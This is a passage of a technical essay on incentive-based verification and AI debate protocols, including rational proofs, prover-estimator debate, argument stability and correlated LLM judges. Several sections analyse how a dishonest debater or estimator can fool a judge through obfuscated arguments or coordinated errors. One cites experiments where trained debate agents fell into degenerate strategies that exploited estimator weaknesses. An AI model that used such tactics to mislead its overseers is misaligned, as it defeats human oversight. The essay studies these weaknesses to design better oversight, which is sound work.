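A bet does better if the verifier only wants a yes or a no. The prover says whether p is above 1/2, the verifier runs the program once, and the prover earns 1 if the program's answer matches the prover's. Saying yes earns p on average and saying no earns 1 - p, so a wrong answer lowers the average payment by twice the distance from p to 1/2, instead of by the square of that distance. Ties need the usual small shift, because both answers would earn the same. The loss is 0.2 when p is 0.6, but still only 2^-99 when p is 1/2 + 2^-100.

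*Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (Musatov and Potapov, 2023) shows that one-message rational proofs can decide exactly the problems in PP when the message has logarithmically many bits. With longer messages, they can decide every problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a PP oracle, and nobody knows whether all of those problems are in PP.

Azar and Micali point out that any process whose output maximises the expected reward can serve as the prover, even if it does not care about money. Training an AI system at best approximates such a process, because it works from individual rewards and not from their expectation. Suppose p is 1/2 + 2^-100. On the same run of the program, the rewards for reporting p and for reporting 1/2 differ by about 2^-100 in one direction or the other, while the average advantage of the true report is 2^-200. Detecting that advantage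 takes around 2^200 runs, about as many as answering the question by sampling. Standard double-precision numbers near 3/4 are also 2^-53 apart, so ordinary software would round both rewards to 0.75. When p is 0.6, the rewards for reporting 0.6 and 0.5 differ by about 0.1 in each run and by 0.01 on average, so several hundred runs are enough.

A model could perhaps learn to count exactly on small formulas. With five variables, a count that is wrong by one lowers the reward by about 0.001, which training might detect. But no known method of exact counting is fast enough in general for 100 variables, so the model may not be able to apply the method it learned to large formulas.

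A prover that pays for its own computation has a further reason to stop early. If it estimates p from k runs, its expected loss is p(1 - p)/k, which is about 1/(4k) when p is near 1/2. Suppose the maximum payment is one dollar and each run costs a hundred-millionth of a dollar. The prover then does best with 5,000 runs, which cost 0.005 cents in total and leave an expected loss of another 0.005 cents. Its estimate is typically off by 0.007, so it can reliably tell whether p is above 1/2 only if p differs from 1/2 by at least a few times that much. An estimate ten times more accurate is the prover's best choice only if the maximum payment is 10,000 times larger. Computing p exactly by trying all 2^100 assignments would cost about 10^22 dollars.

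The verifier is therefore paying for an answer to a gapped question that it could have got by doing the 5,000 runs itself. The scheme makes more sense if the prover already has a good estimate of the probability, as an expert or a trained model might, and if each test takes a person's time. A single human judgement is then enough to make an honest forecast the prover's best choice.

### Requiring a noticeable loss

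Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, study proofs in which a wrong answer must reduce the prover's payment by a noticeable amount, called the utility gap. They keep the maximum payment fixed, because larger payments would widen the gap. Azar and Micali had proposed a stricter requirement in their later work, that every departure from the best strategy reduce the payment noticeably, but their own protocol does not meet it. Chen and colleagues require a loss only when a departure leads the verifier to the wrong final answer.

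Every problem in PSPACE still has a protocol that meets this requirement, even if the loss from lying has to be a constant. The prover first says yes or no. If it says no, it earns 1/2. If it says yes, the two parties run an ordinary interactive proof, and the prover earns 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. A true yes earns at least 2/3 on average and a false one at most 1/3, so either kind of lie lowers the prover's expected payment by at least 1/6. This works for PP with sum-check as the interactive proof, but it brings back the many rounds and the finite field, and it no longer works with a person's judgement.

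A single message is probably not enough for PP if a wrong answer has to lower the prover's expected payment noticeably. Suppose messages have 1,000 bits, the reduction is at least 0.01, and we pick 14 million random coin-flip sequences for the verifier. By Hoeffding's bound, there is a 99% chance that the average payment over these sequences is within 0.005 of the expected payment for all 2^1000 messages at once. The message with the highest average then gives the right answer, and an NP oracle can help find it. A randomised algorithm with an NP oracle could therefore solve any problem that has such a proof. If PP-complete problems had such proofs, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

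*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) characterizes the problems solvable by one-message proofs whose verifier has only logarithmic memory and flips logarithmically many coins. If a wrong answer must lower the prover's expected payment by at least 1/γ, these are exactly the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with about γ queries to an NP oracle, all chosen before any is answered.

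When the computation consults a person, extra rounds don't help with exact counts either. Suppose the question is whether the person would say yes in more than half of M cases, and the verifier asks about at most T of them. If exactly half the cases are yeses, the right answer is no, and the verifier asks about at least one of the noes with probability at most 2T/M. If that case changes to a yes, the prover's old best strategy earns at most 2T/M less than before, but its answer is now wrong. The new best strategy must therefore earn more than the old one did, by at least the required loss for a wrong answer minus 2T/M. Changing a rarely checked yes to a no then raises the best payment again. If the required loss were larger than 2T/M, repeating these changes would eventually push the payment above its maximum. With 2^100 cases and 1,000 questions, the required loss can therefore be at most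 about 1.6 × 10^-27. The simple bet achieves nearly the best possible loss for a verifier who asks one question.

Claims about existence are easier. To find out whether the person would ever say yes, the verifier can pay the prover 1/2 for answering "never", 1 for giving a case where the person says yes, and nothing for giving a case where the person says no. Lying then reduces the prover's payment by at least 1/2, whatever the oracle is.

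The argument about exact counts also applies to several provers who share a payment, but not to a debate, where an opponent can defeat the old strategy immediately by pointing to the changed case. Provers' interests can also conflict only in part. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2017), in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, give an example in which the verifier wants to know whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two linked nodes match. If the first prover says no, it earns $1. Otherwise it sends a colouring, and the second prover earns $1 for approving it or $2 for naming two linked nodes with the same colour, in which case the first prover gets nothing. If the second prover approves the colouring or makes a false accusation, the first prover earns $2. Both do best by being honest, and the verifier looks at no more than two nodes. In a debate, however, one side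 has to lose even if both would have given the same correct answer.

Even with a constant loss, several cooperating provers can establish everything in NEXP, the version of NP in which proofs may be exponentially long. A loss of one over a polynomial allows polynomially many NEXP queries, all chosen in advance. If the provers don't cooperate, later queries may depend on earlier answers, whereas cooperating provers could then answer one query wrongly to gain on the next. These results assume provers with unlimited computation, and the protocols for NEXP rely on algebra much as sum-check does.

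### Rewards for bounded provers

Siyao Guo and co-authors introduced rational arguments, in which the prover has only polynomial time. In their definition, a prover who makes the verifier's answer wrong with noticeable probability must lose a noticeable amount. Their first construction covered computations by circuits of logarithmic depth, and a later one covered all of P, with a verifier that doesn't have to read the whole input. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro (2023) gave the first practical construction for polynomial-time computations.

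An inaccurate report can noticeably reduce the prover's payment here because the sums have only polynomially many terms. If a prover reports how many of 1,000 items pass a test and is off by one, the Brier score reduces its payment by one millionth of the maximum. This loss is small, but it is feasible to run a thousand tests and to offer a larger payment. None of these constructions handles PP-complete questions, because any problem an efficient prover can solve is already in BPP. For harder questions, bounded provers can offer only estimates, and the rewards in the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues must allow for errors in those estimates.

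## Debate protocols that tolerate errors in probabilities

The halving debate rejects an honest debater whose counts are slightly off. A debate that relies on human judgement needs rules that tolerate small errors, because people disagree and a trained model can only estimate how often they would say yes to a given question.

### Predicting what people will say

In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a noisy oracle, which has a fixed probability of answering yes to each question and answers independently each time. One of their examples is a plan for reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The reviewer searches for studies, excludes any with a clear methodological flaw, and analyses the rest. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, and perhaps three in four people would say that a given study does.

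Alice claims that carrying out the plan leads to a yes with probability at least 2/3, and Bob claims that the probability is at most 1/3, so the question is gapped from the start. The debaters go through the computation one bit at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop the whole part of the sum. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most Alice's probability.
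3. Bob may challenge Alice's probability, which ends the debate.

Separate copies of the debaters supply the random numbers, so neither side can adjust its number to the other's. The result is uniformly random as long as one side is honest. If Bob never challenges, the last bit decides the debate. If he challenges a question of judgement, the judge asks people that question many times and compares the share who say yes with Alice's probability. In the caffeine example, Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

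Small errors that pass this test can add up. If a plan needs 1,000 yeses and each has probability 1, lowering every probability to 0.9999 makes the plan fail almost 10% of the time. The theorem therefore assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the computation ends in a yes changes by at most Kδ. A plan that asks one question and copies the answer has K = 1, while the plan that needs 1,000 yeses has K of about 1,000.

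For a K-Lipschitz computation of T steps, the rules set the tolerance at around 1/(150K). If all of Alice's probabilities stay within it, they describe a slightly different population, whose answers would change the final probability by at most 1/150. If one of them is clearly outside it, an honest Bob almost always notices and the judge almost always agrees with him. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. The judge needs on the order of K² answers from people, however large T is, and each honest debater needs on the order of K²T log T steps.

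Suppose the plan asks a large number of separate questions, each with probability 1/2 + ε of a yes, and returns the majority answer. Lowering every probability by slightly more than ε reverses the result, so K is about 1/ε and the judge needs on the order of K², or 1/ε², answers. Sampling needs about as many. If ε is as small as 1/√T, then K² is about T, and the judge might as well ask every question. The protocol is more useful for long plans in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

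The constants in the proof are large. Even with K = 1, the judge collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question. By the same proof, the honest side would still be ahead with a tolerance 15 times looser, which would reduce the number of answers to about 90,000. That is also far too many for a panel of people.

A more basic limitation is that the debaters have to write out every step. For a large change to software, Alice would have to document how and why each part works, including parts that Bob would never question.

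### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in July 2026, follows only one branch of the argument. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into q subclaims, each of which she could split again, for d levels. A fixed rule, such as "most are true" or "all are true", determines from the subclaims whether the claim holds. The whole tree would end in q^d questions for a person to answer.

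In earlier debates, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument, which he can't do if the argument is obfuscated. Here Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is, and Alice has to find an error in his probabilities. At the start, Alice answers the original question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
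2. Bob gives a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims.
3. The software draws one combination from Bob's distribution, and the rule turns it into a 1 (the claim is true) or a 0 (it is false). If Alice said "too low", she earns this value minus Bob's earlier probability, multiplied by a weight. If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that amount.
4. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round. Bob's probability for it is the total probability of the combinations in which it is true.

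After d rounds, a person's answer replaces the random draw. A copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies any evidence the person needs, so Alice can't tailor the evidence to the course of the debate. The game is zero-sum.

The weights depend on a number ρ, which measures how sensitive the argument may be. Alice first earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if a random draw from Bob's opening probability matches her answer. The weight is 1/ρ^d in the first round and is multiplied by ρ at each step, reaching 1 for the person's answer.

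### A majority of nine

An argument step is ρ-stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can't have much effect on the conclusion. More precisely, for every ε, if each subclaim has the wrong truth value with probability at most ε, then the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

Suppose a claim is true if at least five of its nine subclaims are true, and k ≥ 5 of them are. To reverse the conclusion, Bob has to call at least k - 4 of the true subclaims false. He hides this best by choosing k - 4 of them at random, so his answer on each true subclaim is wrong with probability (k - 4)/k. The conclusion is then wrong with probability 1, so ρ must be at least k/(k - 4). No other distribution does better for Bob.

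| Step with nine subclaims | ρ | ρ^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, 5 true | 5 | 625 |
| Majority, 6 true | 3 | 81 |
| Majority, 7 true | 2.33 | about 30 |
| Majority, 8 true | 2 | 16 |
| Majority, 9 true | 1.8 | about 10 |
| All must be true, 9 true | 9 | 6,561 |

The last column is for an argument with four such levels, which ends in 9^4 = 6,561 questions. As a rough guide, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before the rewards carry a useful signal. This is far fewer than the number of questions if every claim rests on a vote of six to three, but no fewer than checking every question would take if every subclaim has to be true.

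For a large vote in which a fraction p of the subclaims are true, ρ is p/(p - 1/2), which is 4 when two thirds are true and 51 when 51% are. When the vote is close, ρ is roughly the inverse of the margin.

The smallest such ρ is the fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in query complexity, which studies how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims such that flipping all their truth values reverses the conclusion. Each sensitive block gets a non-negative weight, and for every subclaim, the blocks containing it can have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight. In a vote of six to three, any two of the six true subclaims form a sensitive block. There are 15 such pairs, and each subclaim is in five of them, so each pair can have weight 1/5, for a total of 3. If the conclusion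 requires all nine subclaims to be true, and they are, each one is a sensitive block by itself, and the total is 9.

Bob can turn the weights into a strategy by misreporting each block with probability ε times its weight. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability at most ε, and the conclusion is wrong with probability ρε.

### Why a dishonest estimator loses

Suppose there is a single level of nine subclaims, six of them true, and a person judges the subclaims directly. With ρ = 3, the weights are 1/9 for the opening, 1/3 for the round and 1 for the person's answer. If Bob honestly gives the main claim probability 1, Alice earns 1/9 in total.

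Suppose Bob says 0 instead. Alice misses the opening reward and replies that his probability is too low. If Bob now tells the truth about the subclaims, the majority comes out true and Alice earns 1/3. He can instead keep lying by picking two of the six true subclaims at random and calling them false. The majority then comes out false, as he said, and Alice earns nothing in that round. But his probability for each true subclaim is now 2/3, so Alice picks one, says "too low", and earns 1 - 2/3 = 1/3 when the person confirms it. Either way, Bob loses 1/3 by lying instead of 1/9.

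The same thing happens with more levels. If Bob's first probability is wrong by e, he saves e/ρ^(d+1) at the opening. Stability lets him shrink the error by at most a factor of ρ from one level to the next, and the weights grow by the same factor. The terms for the levels in between cancel, and Alice earns at least e/ρ^d from the later rounds. Bob therefore does best to be honest.

This is the completeness half of the paper's main theorem. It assumes that, for all but a fraction γ of inputs, Alice can answer the original question and every subclaim that might come up. It also assumes that her argument is ρ-stable for all but a fraction γ of inputs. Then, on at least a fraction 1 - 2γ of inputs, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computation Bob uses.

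Without stability, this fails. Suppose Alice has a true argument with two levels of nine subclaims that must all be true, but the rules still use ρ = 3. Bob says the main claim is false and blames one of its nine subclaims at random, so he gives each a 1/9 chance of being false. When Alice picks one, he divides that chance equally among the nine subclaims below it, giving each 1/81. Bob is consistent throughout, so Alice earns only 1/81, in the last step. An honest Bob would have given her 1/27, so Bob profits by lying even though Alice tells the truth and knows every answer.

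### Marginal and conditional errors

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the 2025 definition of stability. The old definition limited the error in each subclaim's conditional probability, given the subclaims before it, while the new one limits the error in each subclaim's marginal probability, which is not conditioned on the other subclaims. Alice carries one subclaim into the next round with its marginal probability, so she can exploit only the marginal error.

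Whether the limit on errors applies to conditional or marginal probabilities makes a large difference. Suppose all nine subclaims in a majority vote are true and Bob may get each one wrong with probability 10%. If the limit applies to conditional probabilities, five errors are about as unlikely as if his errors were independent, and the conclusion is wrong at most 0.09% of the time. If it applies only to marginal probabilities, Bob can coordinate his errors by calling a random five of the nine subclaims false with probability 18%. He then gets each subclaim wrong 10% of the time, but the conclusion is wrong 18% of the time.

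The post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which accompanied the first version, illustrated stability with an argument in which 90% confidence in each subclaim should give about 95% confidence in the conclusion. No argument can guarantee this under the corrected definition. Bob can take any set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion and call the whole set false 10% of the time, which makes the conclusion wrong 10% of the time. So ρ is at least 1 unless the conclusion doesn't depend on the subclaims.

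The post also reported a theorem that an argument has a stable version whenever there is enough independent evidence for the claims at the bottom of the tree. The method, which goes back to John von Neumann, replaces single pieces of evidence with majority votes. The revised paper's introduction still describes this technique. However, the technique does not remove the problem with conjunctions when the limit is on marginal errors, because Bob's errors can be correlated even when the evidence is independent. Suppose nine claims must all be true and each has a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Bob can pick one claim at random and call all of its evidence false. Bob is then wrong about each piece with probability 1/9, the same as if there were only one piece per claim.

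### Why a dishonest prover gains little

Now suppose Alice is the dishonest one. In the earlier factoring example, the smaller prime is equally likely to be in any of nine intervals, but Alice claims that it is in none of them. Bob knows that one interval contains it, but not which one. He therefore gives the main claim probability 0 and says that exactly one of the nine subclaims is false, with equal chances for each, so his probability for each subclaim is 8/9.

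If Alice picks a subclaim and says "too low", Bob's probability is too low by 1/9 in eight cases out of nine and too high by 8/9 in the ninth, so her average gain is zero. She can do better only if she knows something about where the factor is.

The soundness half of the theorem generalises this. For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

(fraction of inputs she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

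where η can be as small as we like, at a price. Bob's strategy is a circuit with on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² gates, where n is the length of the input, and each gate can run Alice's strategy. So Bob may need more computation than Alice, but he never has to solve a problem that is intractable for her.

The proof builds Bob's probabilities by repeated correction, starting with all 2^q combinations equally likely. Each time some test based on Alice's strategy can tell his predictions from the true answers by at least δ on average, the proof adjusts the predictions in the direction given by the test. After at most about 9 × 2^q/δ² adjustments, no such test remains. This bound does not depend on how large a neural network Alice is.

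Soundness doesn't need stability because one of those tests is the argument's own rule. Alice can apply the rule as easily to a draw from Bob's distribution as to the true answers, so if the results differed noticeably on average, the proof would have corrected Bob's distribution, however sensitive the rule is. Completeness is different because there Bob may be dishonest and choose correlated errors that help him. If a decomposition is unstable, Alice may be unable to win with a true argument, but she still can't gain on average from a false one.

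The first of two reasons to be careful with this guarantee is the size of Bob's circuit. With nine subclaims, four levels and ρ = 3, Alice's reward for honesty is 1/243, so η must be smaller than that. Even at η = 1/243, the formula gives a circuit size of about 10^15 times n, before any hidden constant, while the full tree has only 6,561 questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a constant and expect savings in large trees when ρ is much smaller than q. But 1/η² grows like ρ^(2d) and the tree grows like q^d, so by this bound the savings appear only when ρ is below √q. For a majority of nine, that would require at least seven subclaims to be true.

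The second reason is that nobody can run the procedure that constructs Bob, because each correction uses the true answers. The theorem shows that a good Bob exists, but training has to find him. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. It proves that Alice is right on more than a 1 - 5ε fraction of the inputs once both debaters are close enough to their best strategies. This requires that her knowledge and the stability of her arguments each fail on at most an ε/ρ^(d+1) fraction of the inputs, which is one input in 24,300 for ε = 0.01 and the same four levels.

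Trained agents may not reach the equilibrium described in the theorem. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran controlled experiments with prover-estimator games and found that the agents settled into degenerate strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others reached equilibria in which the debate carried no information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover whether gradient-based training reaches the equilibrium, but it means the incentives alone are weak evidence about what a trained model will do.

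The debaters also have to be similar. A reader of the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where a flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the debaters should be the same model or nearly the same, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. The guarantee would not hold if Alice were much stronger than Bob.

### Sampling the subclaims

In October 2026, Li and colleagues gave a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob checks whether her answers make the conclusion too sensitive. He assigns weights to the subclaims so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. By linear programming duality, this sum equals the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random in proportion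 to its weight, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

Suppose only four of nine subclaims are true, but Alice says that six are. Each of those six has weight 1/2, so the total is 3. At least two of the six must be false, so Bob has at least a 1/3 chance of picking a false one at random, without knowing which they are. With four levels, he reaches a false answer at the bottom with probability at least 1/81, so he catches Alice with probability 99% in 371 repetitions.

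Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every input, and the same strategy for Bob works against every Alice. An honest Alice always wins if she can answer all the subclaims that come up and her decomposition stays within the limit.

The robustness that Chen and colleagues require for single-prover proofs is closely related. If changing a fraction ε of the answers never changes the output, then giving every answer equal weight shows that ρ is at most 1/ε. Li and colleagues can get a smaller ρ when some answers matter more than others, because Bob can give those answers more weight.

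### Exact counts and sampled votes

In the halving debate, Alice's count is right only if the counts for both halves are right, so each step is a conjunction of two subclaims, with ρ = 2. A formula with n variables has n such levels, which makes ρ^n equal to 2^n, the number of assignments. Sampling the subclaims is therefore no better than picking an assignment at random.

If the probability is at least 0.6 or at most 0.4, Alice can use a much more stable argument. She first says which it is. Public coin flips then select 10,000 assignments, and she says which of them satisfy the formula. If the true probability is 0.6, about 6,000 do, and a majority vote among the 10,000 has ρ of about 6, so a limit of 7 allows for random variation. If the true probability is 0.4, only about 4,000 satisfy the formula, but Alice has to claim at least 5,834 to stay within the limit. Nearly a third of her yeses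 are then false, and checking about 13 of them at random is enough to expose her with probability 99%. If checking an assignment takes a person's judgement, the debate needs about 13 judgements, compared with the 231 that the judge would need without debaters.

The coins have to be public because Alice could otherwise pick 10,000 assignments that suit her. The gap is just as important because, if the probability is 1/2 + 2^-100, the sample fraction is about equally likely to fall above or below 1/2, and Alice's argument is very sensitive even when the fraction falls above.

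### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, praised the formal work in a comment on the 2025 post but did not think it should change anyone's view of the problem much. Many honest arguments may be unstable, or stable only in a form that is too long to debate. Barnes read the definition of stability as ruling out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. That was a fair reading in 2025. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but with a ρ equal to the number of steps, which is hardly better in practice.

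Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers who replied, asked why the result should not change people's views, since it reduces obfuscation to a problem of completeness. Barnes answered that obfuscation had always been a completeness problem. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and prover-estimator debate rejects both.

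This is a strong objection, and the replies did not really dispute it. Irving agreed with Barnes and said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. He hoped for more debates with human participants and datasets designed to provoke obfuscation. Pfau suggested testing how often stable arguments exist by asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the proof visible to the debaters but not to the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, and the honest one would then have to argue about which proof is more natural. It isn't obvious what independent evidence could settle that.

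Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But some knowledge may have no compact argument to support it. Barnes credits Christiano with the example of a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing translated texts. Such a model may identify a correct translation without being able to give reasons that a person could check.

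Irving also pointed out that stability is easy to get if Alice does not have to know the answers. She could extend a computation to a finite field, as sum-check does, and produce a lot of evidence for every claim. But a bounded Alice couldn't calculate most of it, so the theorem requires her to be able to answer the subclaims she introduces.

### Is stability necessary?

The revised prover-estimator paper leaves this question open, and Li and colleagues answered part of it. Suppose a fixed tree has d levels, its questions are all different, and every step has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Any method that is right with probability 99% must then ask at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions about human judgement. For four levels of six-to-three votes, that is 80. The bound holds even if Bob is honest, works with the judge and can see the whole tree. It counts his questions as well as the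 judge's, so it applies to the work Bob does to find the flaw as well as the work a person does.

The proof resembles the earlier one about hiding a single yes among 2^30 cases, with a rarely checked sensitive block in place of the single yes. It assumes that the only way to learn an answer is to ask for it. But a different decomposition of the same question may be less sensitive, and debaters may know more about human judgement than a list of separate answers would tell them.

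Barnes's comment describes what that extra knowledge might be. A good mathematician can often tell quickly that a proposed lemma about prime numbers is false, even if writing out the reasons would take many pages. Nobody has a comparable way to tell which of nine intervals contains a prime factor. Barnes hopes for a protocol that could distinguish these two situations and accept long, unstable arguments when the debaters would have known where to find a flaw. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that further progress requires no longer treating human judgement as a black box, and they ask whether Bob could exploit Alice's computational limits.

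Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a more practical way around the problem: treating precise and uncertain claims differently. Debaters would have to supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion, and would use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They call this an optimistic hope, because it requires every relevant question to divide cleanly into these two kinds. The caffeine review might meet this requirement, but a legal contract with 1,000 passages probably wouldn't, because one bad passage can ruin the contract and nobody can prove in Lean that a passage is fair.

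## Restating a question so that it has a gap

When a question has no gap, people can sometimes replace it with a related question that has one. They can ask for an estimate, allow "too close to call" as an answer, draw the threshold at random, or gather more evidence.

### Asking for an estimate

An estimate needs no promise about the probability. By the sampling formula, 26,492 runs of a program give an estimate within 0.01 of the true probability 99% of the time, whatever that probability is. For the running example, the result might be 0.497 ± 0.01.

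Any number from 0.49 to 0.51 would be just as acceptable, and two people who each run the program 26,492 times will usually report different numbers. If they then have to decide whether the probability is above 1/2, they can reach opposite answers, for example when one reports 0.497 and the other 0.503.

They would agree if the algorithm reported the same acceptable number nearly every time. Such an algorithm is called pseudodeterministic. Dixon, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2021), in *Promise Problems Meet Pseudodeterminism*, proved that an efficient algorithm of this kind exists for circuits if and only if every promise-BPP problem has a solution in BPP. Such a solution gives the right answer when the promise holds and a consistent answer when it doesn't. One direction of the proof is short. Given the pseudodeterministic algorithm, the BPP solution answers yes if the algorithm's usual estimate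 for a circuit is at least 1/2, and no otherwise. This answer is reliable on every circuit, although for a probability of exactly 1/2 it depends on which acceptable number the algorithm usually reports.

Whether such an algorithm exists for circuits is an open question. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can't exist if it can only observe samples, such as people's judgements. A row of biased coins, each slightly more likely to land heads than the one before, illustrates why. If the algorithm uses n tosses and neighbouring coins differ by 1/(10n), swapping a coin for its neighbour changes the chance of any result by at most 0.1. If the algorithm reports some number for one coin at least two thirds of the time, it therefore reports that number for the next coin more than half of the time, so the number must be its usual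 answer for that coin too. It would have to report the same number for every coin in the row, even though the first might almost never land heads and the last almost always.

We can still narrow the answer to at most two values by taking an estimate within 0.005 of the true probability and rounding it to the nearest 0.01. If the true probability is 0.503, the result is either 0.50 or 0.51.

### Allowing "too close to call"

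Suppose the answer should be "yes" when the probability is above 0.6, "no" when it is below 0.4, and "too close to call" in between. Applying this rule exactly still requires answering exact threshold questions, now at 0.4 and 0.6 instead of at 1/2.

If "too close" is allowed as an answer, sampling can settle the question as long as the ranges in which each answer is acceptable overlap. For example, "yes" could be acceptable whenever the probability is above 0.5, "no" whenever it is below 0.5, and "too close" whenever it is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. An algorithm can then estimate the probability to within 0.05, which takes 1,060 samples for 99% confidence, and answer "yes" if the estimate is above 0.55, "no" if it is below 0.45, and "too close" otherwise. Its answer is acceptable whenever the estimate is off by less than 0.05.

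Two runs can still disagree. As the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the algorithm's chance of saying "yes" rises smoothly from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so at some point it is 1/2. At that point, one run may say "yes" and another "too close". Two runs are very unlikely to split between "yes" and "no", which could easily happen without the band.

Allowing the answer "too close" is useful if it can lead to a sensible next step, such as a second investigation, but not if somebody has to decide immediately. If a committee treats every "too close" as a no, the algorithm is in effect deciding whether the probability is above 0.55, and cases near 0.55 become as unstable as cases near 0.5 were.

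### Drawing the threshold at random

Another way to avoid close calls is to choose the threshold after the claims are fixed, so that nobody can aim for it. If we draw it uniformly from the interval between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability in question lies within 0.001 of the threshold at most 1% of the time, because the thresholds that close to it span at most 0.002 of the interval's width of 0.2. When it is farther away, the sampling formula gives about 2.3 million samples as enough for 99% confidence.

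That number is pessimistic, because the threshold is usually much more than 0.001 from the true probability. An estimate from k samples misses the true probability by at most 1/(2√k) on average. The answer is wrong only if the threshold falls between the two, which has probability at most 2.5/√k. With 62,500 samples, this bound is 1%.

Impagliazzo, Lei, Pitassi and Sorrell developed the theory behind this method in *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022). They call an algorithm reproducible if two runs on fresh samples nearly always give the same output when they use the same random string. Later work calls this property replicability. Here the shared string is the threshold. Unlike a promise, this requirement applies to every probability, including those close to 1/2.

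*On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (Aamand, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) shows that every replicable yes-or-no test can be put in this form. For a given set of samples, the original test outputs yes for some fraction of its random strings. The new test computes that fraction, draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and outputs yes if the number is below the fraction. It is as accurate as the original and at least as replicable.

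They also show that if the threshold comes from an interval of width w and two runs may disagree with probability τ, the number of samples has to grow with 1/(w²τ²) in the worst case. The proof again uses a row of coins. As the coins go from one end of the interval to the other, the test has to move from no to yes, but replicability lets its probability of answering yes change by only about τ unless it can tell two neighbouring coins apart. The average number of samples grows only with 1/(w²τ), because the algorithm can stop early when the threshold is far away.

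A random shift also makes estimates agree. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) explains how to divide the number line into equal intervals, shift them all by the same random amount, and report the midpoint of the interval that contains the estimate. If the intervals have width 0.1 and two estimates differ by 0.001, a boundary separates them 1% of the time.

The number of samples needed per claim rises quickly with the number of claims. For the total chance of disagreement over 1,000 claims to stay at 1%, the chance for each claim can be only 0.001%. In the worst case, this takes a million times as many samples per claim as allowing each claim a 1% chance.

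A random threshold also has problems that more samples don't solve. We learn whether the probability is above the threshold we drew, which may not be what we wanted to know. At a probability of 0.5 the answer is yes half the time, and at 0.59 it is still no 5% of the time. Two judges who draw their own thresholds will disagree roughly half the time when the probability is 0.5, however many samples they take. If they share a threshold and use it repeatedly, people may learn what it is and prepare claims whose probabilities fall just above it.

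### Gathering more evidence

More evidence can change the probability being estimated, while more samples only estimate the same probability more precisely. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each piece of evidence independently points to the right answer with probability 0.6. A majority of 11 pieces is then right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each piece is a study, the question "is this claim more likely true than not?" may have a narrow margin after one study and a wide margin after many.

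Suppose that all the studies use the same dataset, which has a 10% chance of a flaw that reverses every result. The majority of 101 studies is then right only 88% of the time, and no number of further studies of the same dataset can raise this above 90%. Somebody who overlooked the shared dataset would claim 98% or more. A second dataset with an independent 10% risk would help much more than another hundred studies of the first. If each dataset has enough studies to give the right answer unless it is flawed, and the two agree, they are right with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 99%.

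Language models that judge other models' answers show how strong shared errors can be. If n judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of c, the average of their votes is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n - 1)c)

independent judges. However large n is, this never exceeds 1/c. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open-weight models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. For three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI the correlation was 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since these were about as correlated as models from the same company.

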